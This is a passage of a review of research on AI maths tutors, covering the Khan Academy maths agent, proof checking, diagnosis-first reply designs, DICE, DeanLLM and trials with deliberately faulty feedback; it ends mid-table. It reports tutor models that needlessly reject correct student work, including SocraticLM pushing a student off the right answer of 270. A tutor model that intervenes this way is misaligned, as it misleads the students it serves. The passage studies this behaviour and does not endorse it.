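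The agent checks the student's reasoning before the tutor model replies, rather than interrupting the tutor's chain of thought. This avoids confusion over whose equation is being tested, but every student has to wait for the agent to finish.

Khanmigo has no prepared solution for problems that students bring from elsewhere, so a reasoning model, o3-mini, first writes a solution and a set of hints for the tutor model to consult.

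The best evidence of the agent's value is that maths errors doubled when Khan Academy removed it. Replies came faster, but Khan Academy put the agent back because of the errors. It also reversed a switch to GPT-5, which had made replies faster and less accurate. This account is second-hand, from Stirrup's (2026) summary of a talk by Khan Academy's Kelli Hill. Stirrup was writing for GrowthBook, whose software Khan Academy uses for its experiments. The summary gives no error rates, so "doubled" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 5% to 10%. Still, it suggests that an outside check remained useful well after the period when models often got simple arithmetic wrong.

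Khan Academy then tried to make the agent faster. In each experiment, it randomly assigned conversations to the old or the new version. The table gives the statistically significant results that Udeshi and colleagues report for four changes. *Cognitive engagement* means the student reasons and explains instead of just asking for the answer.

| Change to the maths agent | Speed | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
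| Findings limited to about 50 words | Full reply 32.7% faster | 4.7% more turns per conversation |
| Agent used only in maths courses | Full reply 6.1% faster | 2.6% more turns |
| Agent limited to checking the mathematics | First word 7.9% faster | 85.5% fewer answer giveaways, 18.1% less cognitive engagement, 7.7% more turns |
| GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4o | No significant change | 19.3% more cognitive engagement, 3.5% fewer turns |

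Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in the agent also raised the share of students who got the next problem right without help, by 3.4%. The margin of error was just as large, so the true effect could be close to zero.

In the third change, Khan Academy limited the agent to checking the mathematics the student had already done. Previously, the agent had also worked out the remaining steps and advised the tutor model on what to do. Giveaways probably fell because the tutor model no longer received the rest of the solution. Udeshi and colleagues also think the agent's advice had been diluting their main instructions to the tutor model. A thorough check can therefore make a reply worse if its results reach the tutor model in a form that makes the model more likely to reveal them.

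Khan Academy's blog post about the tests reported a 50% drop in giveaways. Neither text explains the difference, but the blog post may give a figure that wasn't corrected for counting errors. A language model decides which replies gave away the answer, and it misses 29% of giveaways and wrongly flags 3% of other replies. Udeshi and colleagues corrected their results for these errors.

Suppose the true rate fell from 5% to 0.7%, a drop of about 85%. The judge would report

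0.05 × 0.71 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 6.4% before, and 0.007 × 0.71 + 0.993 × 0.03 ≈ 3.5% after

The reported rate would fall by only 45%, because most of the remaining reports would be false alarms. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that the two published figures are compatible.

Udeshi and colleagues attribute the fall in cognitive engagement to students who kept asking for the answer after they no longer received it. They also found that students soon learn new ways to coax answers out of Khanmigo, so part of any gain from withholding answers is lost over time.

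Khan Academy reports in a blog post that maths accuracy held steady when it shortened and limited the agent's work. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judge for maths errors misses 41% of them. The tests covered hundreds of thousands of conversations, enough to reveal even a small rise in the errors the judge can detect. But if a change mainly caused errors of a kind the judge misses, such as accepting a plausible misreading, the measured rate would hardly move.

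Delay also mattered in the product tests. Khan Academy reports that shortening the agent's findings cut the average wait by three seconds. The equation checker takes 25 milliseconds per equation, but it requires access to the tutor's chain of thought while the model is writing it. Developers who use a commercial reasoning model with hidden reasoning don't have that access, so they can't use the checker, trap-aware restarts, or methods that monitor internal activity. A school or company would have to run an open model itself to use these methods, whereas a maths agent works with any model.

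### Checking a student's proof

A proof checker can check arguments that a calculator can't, such as a proof that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all whole numbers. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can confirm each step, but it is hard for students to learn. In *LeanTutor*, Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) built a trial system that lets students write proofs in ordinary English and uses Lean in the background.

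A language model translates the student's proof into Lean one step at a time. After each step, Lean checks everything so far. If Lean reports only that the proof is unfinished, the system accepts the step and continues. If Lean reports any other error, the system marks the step as wrong and stops, which locates the first error.

The system then discards the wrong step and looks for a way to continue. A language model proposes 12 possible next steps, and Lean rejects those that don't work. The search also excludes theorems the student hasn't reached yet and steps that lead back to an earlier point. It stops when it finds a complete proof or reaches a depth of eight steps. Finally, the language model turns the result into an explanation of the error, a hint and an explicit next step.

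Lean checks Lean proofs extremely reliably, but translating proofs into Lean is error-prone. Patel and colleagues tested this translation on short proofs about whole numbers, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. With only a list of the permitted theorems and some examples, the model faithfully translated 33% of the steps in correct proofs. Adding a teacher's proof of the same theorem raised this to 57%. Even then, the model faithfully translated only 18% of correct proofs in full when it worked step by step, and 27% when it translated the whole proof at once. For incorrect proofs, the best rate was 30%.

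A mistranslation can produce either kind of wrong verdict. If the model mistranslates a correct step, Lean may reject it and the student gets a false alarm. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish such a failure from a student's mistake. The opposite error, in which the model silently corrects a student's mistake while translating and Lean accepts the result, is harder to notice. Models made similar corrections when describing handwritten schoolwork.

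A newer model would probably translate better, as Patel and colleagues expect. But they wrote the proofs themselves and made the incorrect ones by deleting a step, so the translation rates come from tidier work than a tutor would receive from students.

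## Turning a correct diagnosis into a useful reply

Checking a student's work helps only if the tutor's reply uses the result. Even when its prompt accurately describes the reversed equation, a tutor model can write "Check your calculations carefully."

Tutors that verify before replying use one model call to judge the student's solution and a second to write the reply, with that judgement in its prompt. The case for this design rests on three claims: replies often fail because the model misjudged the student's error, a separate check judges the error better, and the model writing the reply uses that check. The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good. The third is harder to test, and the most direct experiment so far counts against it.

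### Checking first, replying second

Daheim and colleagues tested the design in 2024 on MathDial, a collection of conversations between human teachers and a language model playing the student. For each school word problem, the student's wrong solution was the most common wrong one among 50 solutions sampled from GPT-3.5. Daheim and colleagues built VtG, the set of 1,002 teacher-marked solutions described earlier, from this collection. The teachers had a correct solution to compare, and where two of them marked the same solution, they mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). Daheim and colleagues also added correct solutions so that a model couldn't score well by always reporting a mistake.

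They compared several kinds of check. For the student who got 72 for the box, the results might look like this:

- *Verdict:* the solution is wrong.
- *Step number:* 1.
- *Error category:* the student misinterpreted the problem. (The method, from earlier work, has six categories.)
- *Error description:* in step 1, the student made twice the length equal to the height, but the problem makes the length twice the height.
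- *Step alignment:* a list of the student's steps that match a correct solution, the steps that are missing and the steps that are extra.

Step alignment scores how similar in meaning each student step is to each step of the correct solution. A program then finds the pairing with the best total score, keeping the steps in order and penalizing each unpaired step. On 30 solutions that people had paired by hand, the best version was 61% accurate, compared with 44% for random scores. The method could easily fail on the box example, because "2 × length = 6" and "length = 2 × 6" look so alike that the program might pair them.

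Teachers then rated replies to 40 conversations. A reply was *targeted* if it pointed out the root cause of the mistake, *correct* if it agreed with the correct solution, and *actionable* if it gave the student something to do without giving away the full answer.

| Who wrote the reply | Targeted | Correct | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no separate check | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 with an error category | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
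| GPT-3.5 with an error description | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 with a step alignment | 57.5% | 60% | 27.5% |
| Human teacher | 35% | 45% | 42.5% |

Giving the second model a description of the error raised the number of correct replies from 15 to 25 out of 40. Giving it an error category didn't improve correctness, probably because the model still had to find the error from a word like "misinterpreted".

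These ratings are rough, because agreement was little better than chance (kappa between 0.13 and 0.25) on the nine conversations that more than one teacher rated. The human teachers' own replies also scored below GPT-3.5's best ones. GPT-3.5 may have done better, but a teacher who opens with "How did you get your first line?" would also lose marks for not naming the error, even if the question was good.

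Daheim and colleagues also compared replies that followed a correct error description with replies that followed an incorrect one. With Llama 3 70B, 82% of replies were targeted and 71% were correct after a correct description, compared with 42% and 33% after an incorrect one. With GPT-3.5, replies were equally correct in both cases and only slightly more targeted after a correct description. The large gap for Llama may come partly from differences in problem length. Llama described the error correctly in 87.5% of problems with three-step solutions but only half of those with five steps, and it is also harder to write a good reply to a longer problem.

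*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) tests the verdict and the solution separately by training versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with different information in the prompt. GPT-5 judged 46.3% of the replies factually correct when the prompt contained only the conversation, 49.7% when it also included the correct solution, 55.6% when it instead included a verdict on the student's answer, and 59.7% when it included both. A yes-or-no verdict therefore improved factual correctness more than a full solution did. After a second stage of training, the version with both still did best, but the version with only the verdict fell to 39.2%.

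The model in this study was always given correct verdicts and solutions, but even its best version often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work. Petukhova and colleagues made 20,000 more training examples with altered numbers, which raised its factual accuracy from 60.1% to 70.1%. A tutor that has to produce its own verdicts and solutions would probably do worse.

### Tutors with a deliberately wrong diagnosis

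*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tutors use a diagnosis by changing the diagnosis and keeping everything else the same. The tutors were five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini played a student who had given a wrong answer because of a particular misconception. After up to five turns of tutoring, the student attempted a new problem that tested the same idea, and a language model judged whether the student now understood.

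In one version of the experiment, the tutor's prompt named the student's actual misconception. In another, it named a different misconception of the same broad type (factual, procedural or conceptual), and in a third, it included no diagnosis. Across 106 scenarios and the five tutors, the success rate, averaged over three judges, was 74.1% with the right diagnosis, 77.7% with the wrong one and 74.0% with none. Surprisingly, the right diagnosis brought no measurable benefit, and the advantage of the wrong one was small enough to be due to chance.

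Lee and colleagues then put the diagnosis at the top of the prompt and told the tutor to address it directly. Success, as scored by a single judge, was 81.7% with the right diagnosis and 82.1% with the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, succeeding 88.7% of the time with the right diagnosis and 74.5% with the wrong one, while the other four tutors did slightly better with the wrong one. If the two sets of dialogues are treated as independent, a gap as large as Llama's would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so some models may use a diagnosis when the prompt explicitly tells them to.

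The researchers leave four explanations open:

- The extra information adds little to ordinary tutoring.
- The tutors ignored it.
- The simulated student recovered whatever the tutor said.
- The judges couldn't tell good results from bad ones.

They think that the second and third are the most likely, perhaps in combination.

Ignoring a wrong diagnosis can be sensible. If the prompt says that the student with the box confuses volume with area, but the student has multiplied three sides, a good tutor should trust the student's work. But this doesn't explain why the right diagnosis failed to help. In a separate test, the best of the five tutors picked the correct misconception from a list of 55 only 54.5% of the time, so the right diagnosis gave all of them information they often lacked.

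The simulated student is a more serious concern. GPT-5-mini solved 98.1% of the new problems when it wasn't playing a role, 6.6% when it played the student without any tutoring, and about 81% after tutoring. The 6.6% shows, as Lee and colleagues argue, that the simulated student really adopts the misconception, but it doesn't show that the tutor has to say the right thing to remove it. GPT-5-mini can do the mathematics all along, and its instructions allow it to show more understanding as the tutoring takes effect. A real student with the same misconception lacks that hidden ability. A comparison with a tutor that offered only encouragement would show how much improvement comes from any conversation at all.

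The success rate depended much more on how success was measured than on the diagnosis. In a related experiment with the same tutors, Lee and colleagues scored 2,250 dialogues in three ways. A program that looked for the exact answer counted 42.1% as successes, a more flexible program that looked for the right number counted 45.8%, and GPT-5-mini as judge counted 81.3%. The judge passed 949 dialogues that failed the exact match. Of these, 222 contained the right number in another form. The flexible program didn't find the right number in the other 727, but the judge passed them based on the student's reasoning.

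Three people who rated 100 of the clearer dialogues found 88% successful, close to the judge's 89% and far from the 52% measured by exact match. But the researchers had told both the people and the judge to look for conceptual understanding, so they were likely to agree. A teacher marking a test might well prefer a stricter standard. Still, the diagnosis made little difference by either measure. The main versions of the experiment gave the tutor varying amounts of correct or model-generated information, and success differed among them by 3.1 points on the exact match and 4.9 points according to the judge.

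Adak and colleagues report that *Can large language models match tutoring system adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) found that language models adapted their teaching only to a limited extent when given information about a student's errors or the skills involved. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 20 estimated what the student knew, and only nine of those also used the estimate to choose a reply under an explicit teaching policy and measured an outcome.

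The wrong-diagnosis experiment used tutors built on small models, so it doesn't show what frontier models do. Developers can run a simpler version on their own tutor, without any students, by swapping the diagnosis in the prompt and checking whether the reply changes. If the reply stays much the same, better diagnosis is unlikely to improve the tutoring until the model has learned to use it.

### Three ways to redirect a student

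Some good replies need very little diagnosis, which may be another reason a wrong diagnosis did so little harm. A tutor can redirect the student's reasoning about the box in at least three ways.

The tutor can *point to the step* by saying, "Look at your first line again. Does it match the problem?" This only requires knowing where the error is. It works well for a slip, because a student who wrote the equation backwards by accident will probably see the mistake, but a student who believes the equation is right will reread it and find nothing wrong.

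The tutor can *ask a question whose answer contradicts the error*. In the worked example, asking which side is longer does this, because the right answer doesn't fit with a length of 3. The tutor has to know what the student will accept as true. If the student says the height is longer, there is no contradiction yet.

The tutor can also *give a parallel case*, such as "Ana is twice as old as Ben, and Ben is 6. How old is Ana?" Most students will say 12 without writing an equation. The tutor can then ask for the equation and have the student compare it with the one for the box. This kind of reply depends most on the diagnosis, because the new case has to contain the same difficulty. If the tutor wrongly thinks the problem is multiplication and offers an easier volume to calculate, the student will get it right and learn nothing about the length.

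Lee and colleagues compared five teaching strategies, including counterexamples, analogies and pointing out contradictions, and found success rates within 6.7 points of each other. This is weak evidence that all strategies work equally well, because the strategies overlapped a good deal in practice. A count of typical words and phrases showed that only the tutors told to use Socratic questions mostly wrote in the style of their assigned strategy.

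A tutor can redirect a student's chain of thought without changing what the student believes, as one of the study's scenarios shows. The simulated student had to add up a runner's weekly minutes after one day's run was shortened by 20 minutes and another day's was lengthened by 10. The student reached the right total, 290, when the tutor used either a counterexample or Socratic questions, but then failed a new problem with every tutor and strategy.

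Outside mathematics, a tutor can choose its reply according to what is missing from the student's argument. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a system that does this. It divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. For example, a student might argue that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals. If the student gives no evidence, LFTutor asks for some. If the link between the friend and the candidate is missing, it challenges the assumption. It offers a direct refutation only once the argument is complete. In a pilot study without this structure, GPT-4o used a single strategy in 90% of simulated dialogues, usually suggesting that the student consider the wider context.

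### Planning a path to a contradiction

A single question often isn't enough to bring out a contradiction. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025) have a language model plan a complete *reasoning trajectory* before the tutor asks anything. The trajectory is a series of statements about what the student's program does, ending with one that contradicts the misconception behind the bug.

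Al-Hossami (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Socratic Debugging Conversations*, gives an example that suits the method. A student writes a Python function to calculate factorials. It should return 1 for the input 1 but returns 0. The function starts with the value 1 and multiplies it by each number in range(n). The student believes that range(n) runs from 1 to n, when it actually runs from 0 to n − 1. One possible trajectory is:

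1. The function starts with the value 1.
2. The only thing it does to that value is multiply it by the numbers in range(1).
3. It returns 0.
4. Multiplying 1 by some numbers gives 0 only if one of them is 0.
5. So range(1) contains 0.

The last statement contradicts the student's belief. The tutor turns each step into a question, such as "What would you have to multiply 1 by to get 0?", and leaves the student to draw the conclusion. Letting students discover the conflict themselves is meant to change the belief permanently, not just the line of code.

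Al-Hossami tried the same bug on two products in October 2025. ChatGPT in its normal mode explained the bug and supplied the corrected code. Gemini's Guided Learning mode was meant for teaching, but it only restated the correct rule when the student stated the false belief about range(n), then gave more examples when the student was still confused. These are single conversations, but they show how a tutor can correctly identify a misconception without giving the student any reason to doubt it.

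The best language models produced correct trajectories for up to 91% of problems, and up to 98.7% of the tutor's turns were valid, meaning they prompted the student to take the next step without stating it. Planning a trajectory therefore seems harder than following it. Another language model made these judgements, so the figures don't measure whether real students change their beliefs.

A wrong diagnosis also has worse consequences when the tutor follows a planned path. Al-Hossami and Bunescu start from a known misconception. If the student in the example knew how range(n) works and had forgotten to start at 1, the five steps would lead the student to something they already believed.

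### When not to intervene

Sometimes the most useful reply is a brief "Yes, go on." Tutor models have difficulty with this, partly because a long conversation makes them more likely to judge a message wrong. Lee and colleagues had their five tutors judge 2,262 student messages, three-quarters of which were correct. When the models saw only the student's last message, they marked 56% of them wrong on average. With the full conversation, this rose to 80%, and they identified only 20% of the correct messages as correct.

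*DICE* includes a conversation in which needless help did harm. The problem was to find the cost of printing and binding ten copies of a manuscript, including tax. A person playing the student gave the correct answer, 270. SocraticLM replied that this seemed to be the cost before tax, and the student changed the answer to 250. After more questions the student returned to 270, but SocraticLM objected again and accepted the answer only when the student gave it a third time.

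*DICE* traces this behaviour to training data. The people or models who wrote the example replies usually knew the answer, so they could see exactly what each student needed. A tutor that imitates them learns to intervene confidently even though it lacks that information.

The proposed remedy is to decide whether to intervene before writing anything. A small model chooses between accepting the student's work and five kinds of intervention, such as correcting arithmetic or giving a conceptual hint. To train it, the researchers estimated the value of each intervention:

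value = expected progress after the intervention − expected progress after accepting

A simulated student continued the dialogue from each point several times, and a judge scored its next response as 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none. If scores average 0.75 after a hint and 0.5 after acceptance, the hint has a value of 0.25. Nearly half of the interventions in the existing data had a value of zero or less, and training gave them no weight. One version also has the tutor intervene only if the model assigns intervention at least 1.28 times the probability of acceptance.

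The researchers compared this version with other tutors in sessions of three related problems (easy, medium and hard) with 20 turns in total. Over-intervention means interrupting a student who is already right.

| Tutor | Sessions with all three problems solved | Over-intervention | Wrong final answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on MathDial | 8.0% | 90.4% | 0.8% |
| Model prompted to be Socratic | 21.6% | 88.0% | 7.6% |
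| SocraticLM | 37.6% | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| *DICE* | 56.4% | 2.8% | 0% |

The last column depends on a separate check that verifies an answer before the tutor accepts it. When the researchers removed this check from *DICE*, the tutor accepted 29.1% of wrong final answers. In tests on single problems, which also counted wrong answers to intermediate questions, *DICE* accepted at least a third of the wrong responses. A tutor can easily stop interrupting good work by interrupting less often, but it has to judge work correctly to stop approving bad work.

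The estimated values also cover only one response ahead, and they come from a student simulated by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Asking a student to explain a correct step might help several problems later, but it would have no value under this measure.

### Reviewing the draft before the student sees it

A tutor program can make one more check after the model drafts its reply. Only a check at this stage can catch a contradictory reply, where the tutor's chain of thought is sound but the message doesn't match it. Human tutors checked the drafts in the UK trial of LearnLM, but a second model is faster and cheaper.

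Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, call the second model a "dean", after the head of a university faculty. It reads the assignment, the student's work and the draft, then scores the draft on 16 points. Six concern the content, such as how specific it is, and seven concern the kind of feedback, such as whether it suggests a next step. The other three are types of false statement. For the box, they might be:

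- a conflict with the student's work: "You forgot to multiply by the width."
- a contradiction within the reply: "72 is correct, but your length is wrong, so the volume should be larger."
- a conflict with known facts: "To find the volume, multiply the length by the height."

If a draft fails, the program can ask the tutor model for another or choose the best of several.

To measure the dean's accuracy, three researchers labelled 200 pieces of AI feedback on computer science assignments. The assignments and submissions were artificial copies of real coursework. The best dean overall, GPT-4.1 trained on 100 of the labelled examples, matched 79.8% of the human labels. On a smaller set of 16 that all three had labelled, the researchers themselves averaged 78.3%.

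The dean was much weaker at recognising false statements, the skill that matters most for reasoning errors. It matched 81.3% of those labels with a kappa of 0.36, compared with 89.7% and 0.70 for the researchers. The percentages understate the gap because most feedback contains no false statements, so a dean that rarely flags any will usually be right. GPT-4.1 without the extra training matched 80.7% of the labels with a kappa of 0.12, which is hardly better than chance.

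The reasoning model o3-pro, when its prompt included examples, did best on false statements, with a score of 86.0% and a kappa of 0.43. These figures may overstate its performance, because the researchers could consult suggestions from o3 and o3-pro while they labelled. A developer might still prefer a reasoning model to check the facts and a specially trained one to judge the teaching.

Qian and colleagues didn't have any tutor rewrite its feedback after a review, so their study measures how well a dean spots bad drafts, not how much the final replies improve.

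The dean's task would be easier if it had something definite to compare the draft with. LFTutor's reviewer, for example, checks whether a reply carries out the chosen strategy and stays on the subject. A mathematics tutor could likewise give its reviewer the verified solution and the error description. In the box example, the reviewer would then only have to detect that "You forgot to multiply by the width" doesn't match a description of a reversed equation. But a reply that follows a wrong description will still pass.

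## Whether fewer reasoning errors mean more learning

A reviewer that stops "You forgot to multiply by the width" from reaching the student with the box makes the reply more accurate, but may not help the student learn more. Most of the studies described so far can't settle this because they scored solutions, verdicts and replies rather than learning. False statements presumably do some harm, but a student may notice an error and think harder because of it, or may never read the message.

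*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, mentions that a tutor's error could be productive if the student catches it and learns to think critically. The assistant's developers doubted that this happens often and tried to minimize errors. In 2025, two research groups tested the effect of errors by deliberately giving learners faulty help, and their results seem to conflict.

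### Two experiments with deliberate errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied an introductory statistics chatbot that they had programmed to make certain factual errors. A university press release, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), describes the set-up. The 177 participants, who were college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they wanted. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

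Even with these resources and the bonus, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Errors that participants didn't detect also harmed their learning and their confidence in their ability.

Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so more than 15% may have been suspicious. The study was also a quasi-experiment that relied partly on statistical adjustment to make the groups comparable. But the gap in accuracy was at least 30 percentage points, which is probably too large for the remaining differences between the groups to explain.

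Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which solved 12 mathematics problems on an online learning platform. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, one received feedback with errors in half of the messages, one received feedback with errors in every message, and one received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

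Learners whose feedback always contained errors improved significantly more than those who received no feedback, as did learners who received accurate feedback. The group with errors in every message also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused than the group without feedback.

### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues compared faulty help with accurate help, while Steinbach and colleagues got their surprising result by comparing it with no help. A tutor that makes mistakes can easily be worse than an accurate tutor and better than no tutor, so the two experiments' results don't directly contradict each other.

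The outcome measures differed too. The 25% to 30% is accuracy on practice problems while the faulty chatbot was available. A participant who copied a false statement into an answer would lose the mark immediately, whether or not the false idea lasted. Practice scores can be a poor guide to learning. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved high-school mathematics students' practice scores but lowered their scores on a later exam without it. Li and colleagues also found harm to learning, but the 30-point gap doesn't measure the size of that harm.

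The errors were probably not equally visible either. A miscalculation such as 6 × 4 × 12 = 248 is easy to check, but a fluent, false account of a new concept is the kind of error whose effect Herklotz and colleagues called "silent". According to Stevens News, some participants saw no need to check a reply that didn't conflict with what they already knew. This is a sensible shortcut for an expert, but a beginner may know too little for a false reply to conflict with anything.

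Steinbach and colleagues also varied how often errors occurred. The group with errors in half of its messages did not improve significantly, although one would expect it to fall between the other two feedback groups. With about 63 learners in each group, this could be chance. Or perhaps learners misled every time soon stop trusting the feedback, while those misled half the time have to judge each message separately. If so, the group with errors in every message is a poor model of a real tutor. GPT-4's feedback in the Munich statistics exam was faulty only 7% of the time, which would give a student little reason to be suspicious.

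"Errors in every message" means that each message had at least one error, but those messages may also contain plenty of correct material. A worked solution with one wrong line can still show a learner how to approach the problem.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners benefited from always-faulty feedback because they detected the errors, spent longer on the feedback and engaged with it more deeply. The extra time and confusion fit this account, but the extra time alone might have produced the gain. A comparison group that received no feedback but had to spend as long on the problems would help separate the two explanations.

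Prior knowledge helped learners in both experiments. In the mathematics experiment, learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, but its effect on their learning gains was not reliably different from its effect on other learners' gains. In the statistics experiment, learners with less prior knowledge suffered larger drops in accuracy when the chatbot made errors. Stevens News reports that women also suffered larger drops, and that non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Li therefore suggests introducing a chatbot later in a course, once students know the basics. This would protect students from some errors but withhold help when many of them need it most.

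### Wrong approval and wrong criticism

Students are unlikely to question being told that they are right. An earlier study of automatic grading, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), compared the effects of marking wrong answers right with those of marking right answers wrong. Students in an introductory computer science course described in English what pieces of Python code did. A program graded the descriptions, and the students then answered slightly changed versions of the same problems.

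Marking a wrong answer as right harmed learning, largely because students didn't detect the mistake. Whatever the grade, the feedback included sample answers and a labelled diagram, which gave students the information they needed. But many skimmed or skipped the feedback once they saw that they had passed, and those who read it seemed reluctant to admit that an answer was wrong after the program had accepted it.

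Marking a right answer as wrong had less consistent effects. It harmed students who took an online survey but not those who were interviewed. The researchers think having to explain their thinking after each piece of feedback protected the interviewees. When wrong criticism did cause harm, it was often because students reworded a good answer until it was too vague to earn the mark.

Stronger students were worse at noticing that the program had accepted a wrong answer, and their later results fell further, possibly because they were more confident in their mistakes. Prior knowledge therefore helps students catch some tutor errors, such as 248 for someone who knows the multiplication table, but it doesn't help when the tutor approves a wrong idea they are already sure of.

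This matters for language-model tutors because they are much better at confirming right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. If the grading results carry over to tutoring, students are least likely to question the mistake tutors make most often, which is accepting a wrong answer. Unlike a grade, though, a tutor can keep objecting to a correct answer, as SocraticLM did with the student who correctly answered 270 and then changed the answer. A tutor that searches correct answers for bad reasoning may also raise far more false alarms. Developers have to consider both how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does.

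### Shorter replies and open uncertainty

If students overlook a chatbot's errors because it sounds confident and writes at length, changing how it writes might help. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports another quasi-experiment, which tested two such changes.

Shorter chatbot replies made learners better at detecting errors that contained a logical fallacy, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more. This is plausible, since a gap in the logic is easier to see in a short argument, while a false fact looks much the same whatever the reply's length.

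The other chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that the warnings had to be more credible, and that learners needed a way to stay engaged when they stopped using the chatbot.

A warning on every message doesn't help a student decide which ones to doubt. At Munich's error rate of 7%, it would appear on 93 sound texts for every 7 faulty ones. A detector might instead flag 60% of the faulty texts and 5% of the sound ones (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 texts, it would put warnings on 42 of the 70 faulty ones and about 47 of the 930 sound ones, so nearly half of the warnings would be correct. The kinds of checks that help a tutor correct itself could therefore also help it decide when to express uncertainty. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*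 similarly recommends that the system say so when it doesn't understand a question or can't tell whether a solution is correct.

Tutors could also teach students to check answers for themselves. But in the Munich exam, Herklotz and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave advice on monitoring one's own learning far less often than any other kind of feedback.

### Supervised tutoring in UK schools

Another way to protect students is to have a person read every message before the student sees it. Google and the mathematics platform Eedi did this in a classroom trial of LearnLM, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

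The platform gave 91 of the students a pre-written hint about the misconception behind their answer when they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 chatted with a tutor instead, who was randomly chosen each time to be either a person working alone or LearnLM supervised by a person. The 17 human tutors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts before the student saw it. They approved 74.4% without any change, or 76.4% if we include drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji.

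The table gives the share of students who succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The first column is weak evidence of learning because students in the two tutoring groups had just discussed that question. The last column is more informative because the next unit covered a new topic. Students who had needed no help on the previous unit got the new unit's first question right 69.0% of the time, and those tutored by supervised LearnLM came close to that level.

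LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Its advantage over hints is clearer, at about 10 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4. But when a student cancelled a tutoring session before it started, the researchers counted it as a hint, so the comparison with hints is less reliable than the comparison with human tutors.

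Human tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, so it is impossible to say what LearnLM would have achieved by itself. Of those changes, 44% adjusted the pace, often to let a student move on after getting the answer. Tutors said in interviews that LearnLM's questions sometimes continued until students became frustrated. Without supervision, some students might therefore have given up for reasons unrelated to LearnLM's accuracy.

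The trial also can't show how much harm LearnLM's errors would have done, because the tutors corrected the ones they noticed. Of the five factual errors found in the 3,617 drafts, one was a mathematical error about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, one was a stray Chinese word for "triangle", and three were hallucinations, such as naming an answer option "Certain", which the tutor had to change to "Impossible".

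The count of five drafts with factual errors is a minimum, because after the trial the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or replaced. The review would have missed any false statement that a tutor had approved. The category "factual error" was also narrow. A third of the changes, or about 310, improved factual or contextual clarity, but the researchers counted only five drafts as containing errors.

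LearnLM also had an easier task than most AI tutors. Each wrong option in an Eedi question corresponds to a known misconception, so the prompt could include the student's probable misconception and explanations of the right and wrong answers. LearnLM didn't have to solve the problem or diagnose the mistake by itself. The low error rate is good evidence for supplying this information where it exists, but weak evidence of how accurately a tutor would reason without it.

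### Whether precise correction adds anything

In the Eedi trial, tutoring worked better than pre-written hints, even though the hints also addressed the student's particular misconception. This suggests that the advantage of tutoring may come less from precise correction than from what the student has to do next.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested the two separately. They recruited 400 adults in the United States who could not set up a simple equation for the length of a fence. Each attempted three practice problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so the correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

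After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation only
- the equation with a general, pre-written explanation and a diagram
- the same explanation and diagram with two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about the participant's own mistake
- a chat in which Gemini 3.5 Flash asked guiding questions and withheld the answer until the participant had found it or the tutor had replied six times.

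The participants then took a test that included harder versions of the practice problems, a problem like the one they had failed at the start, and a challenge that combined several features.

| Feedback | Harder versions of practice problems | Problem like the first one | Challenge problem | Practice time |
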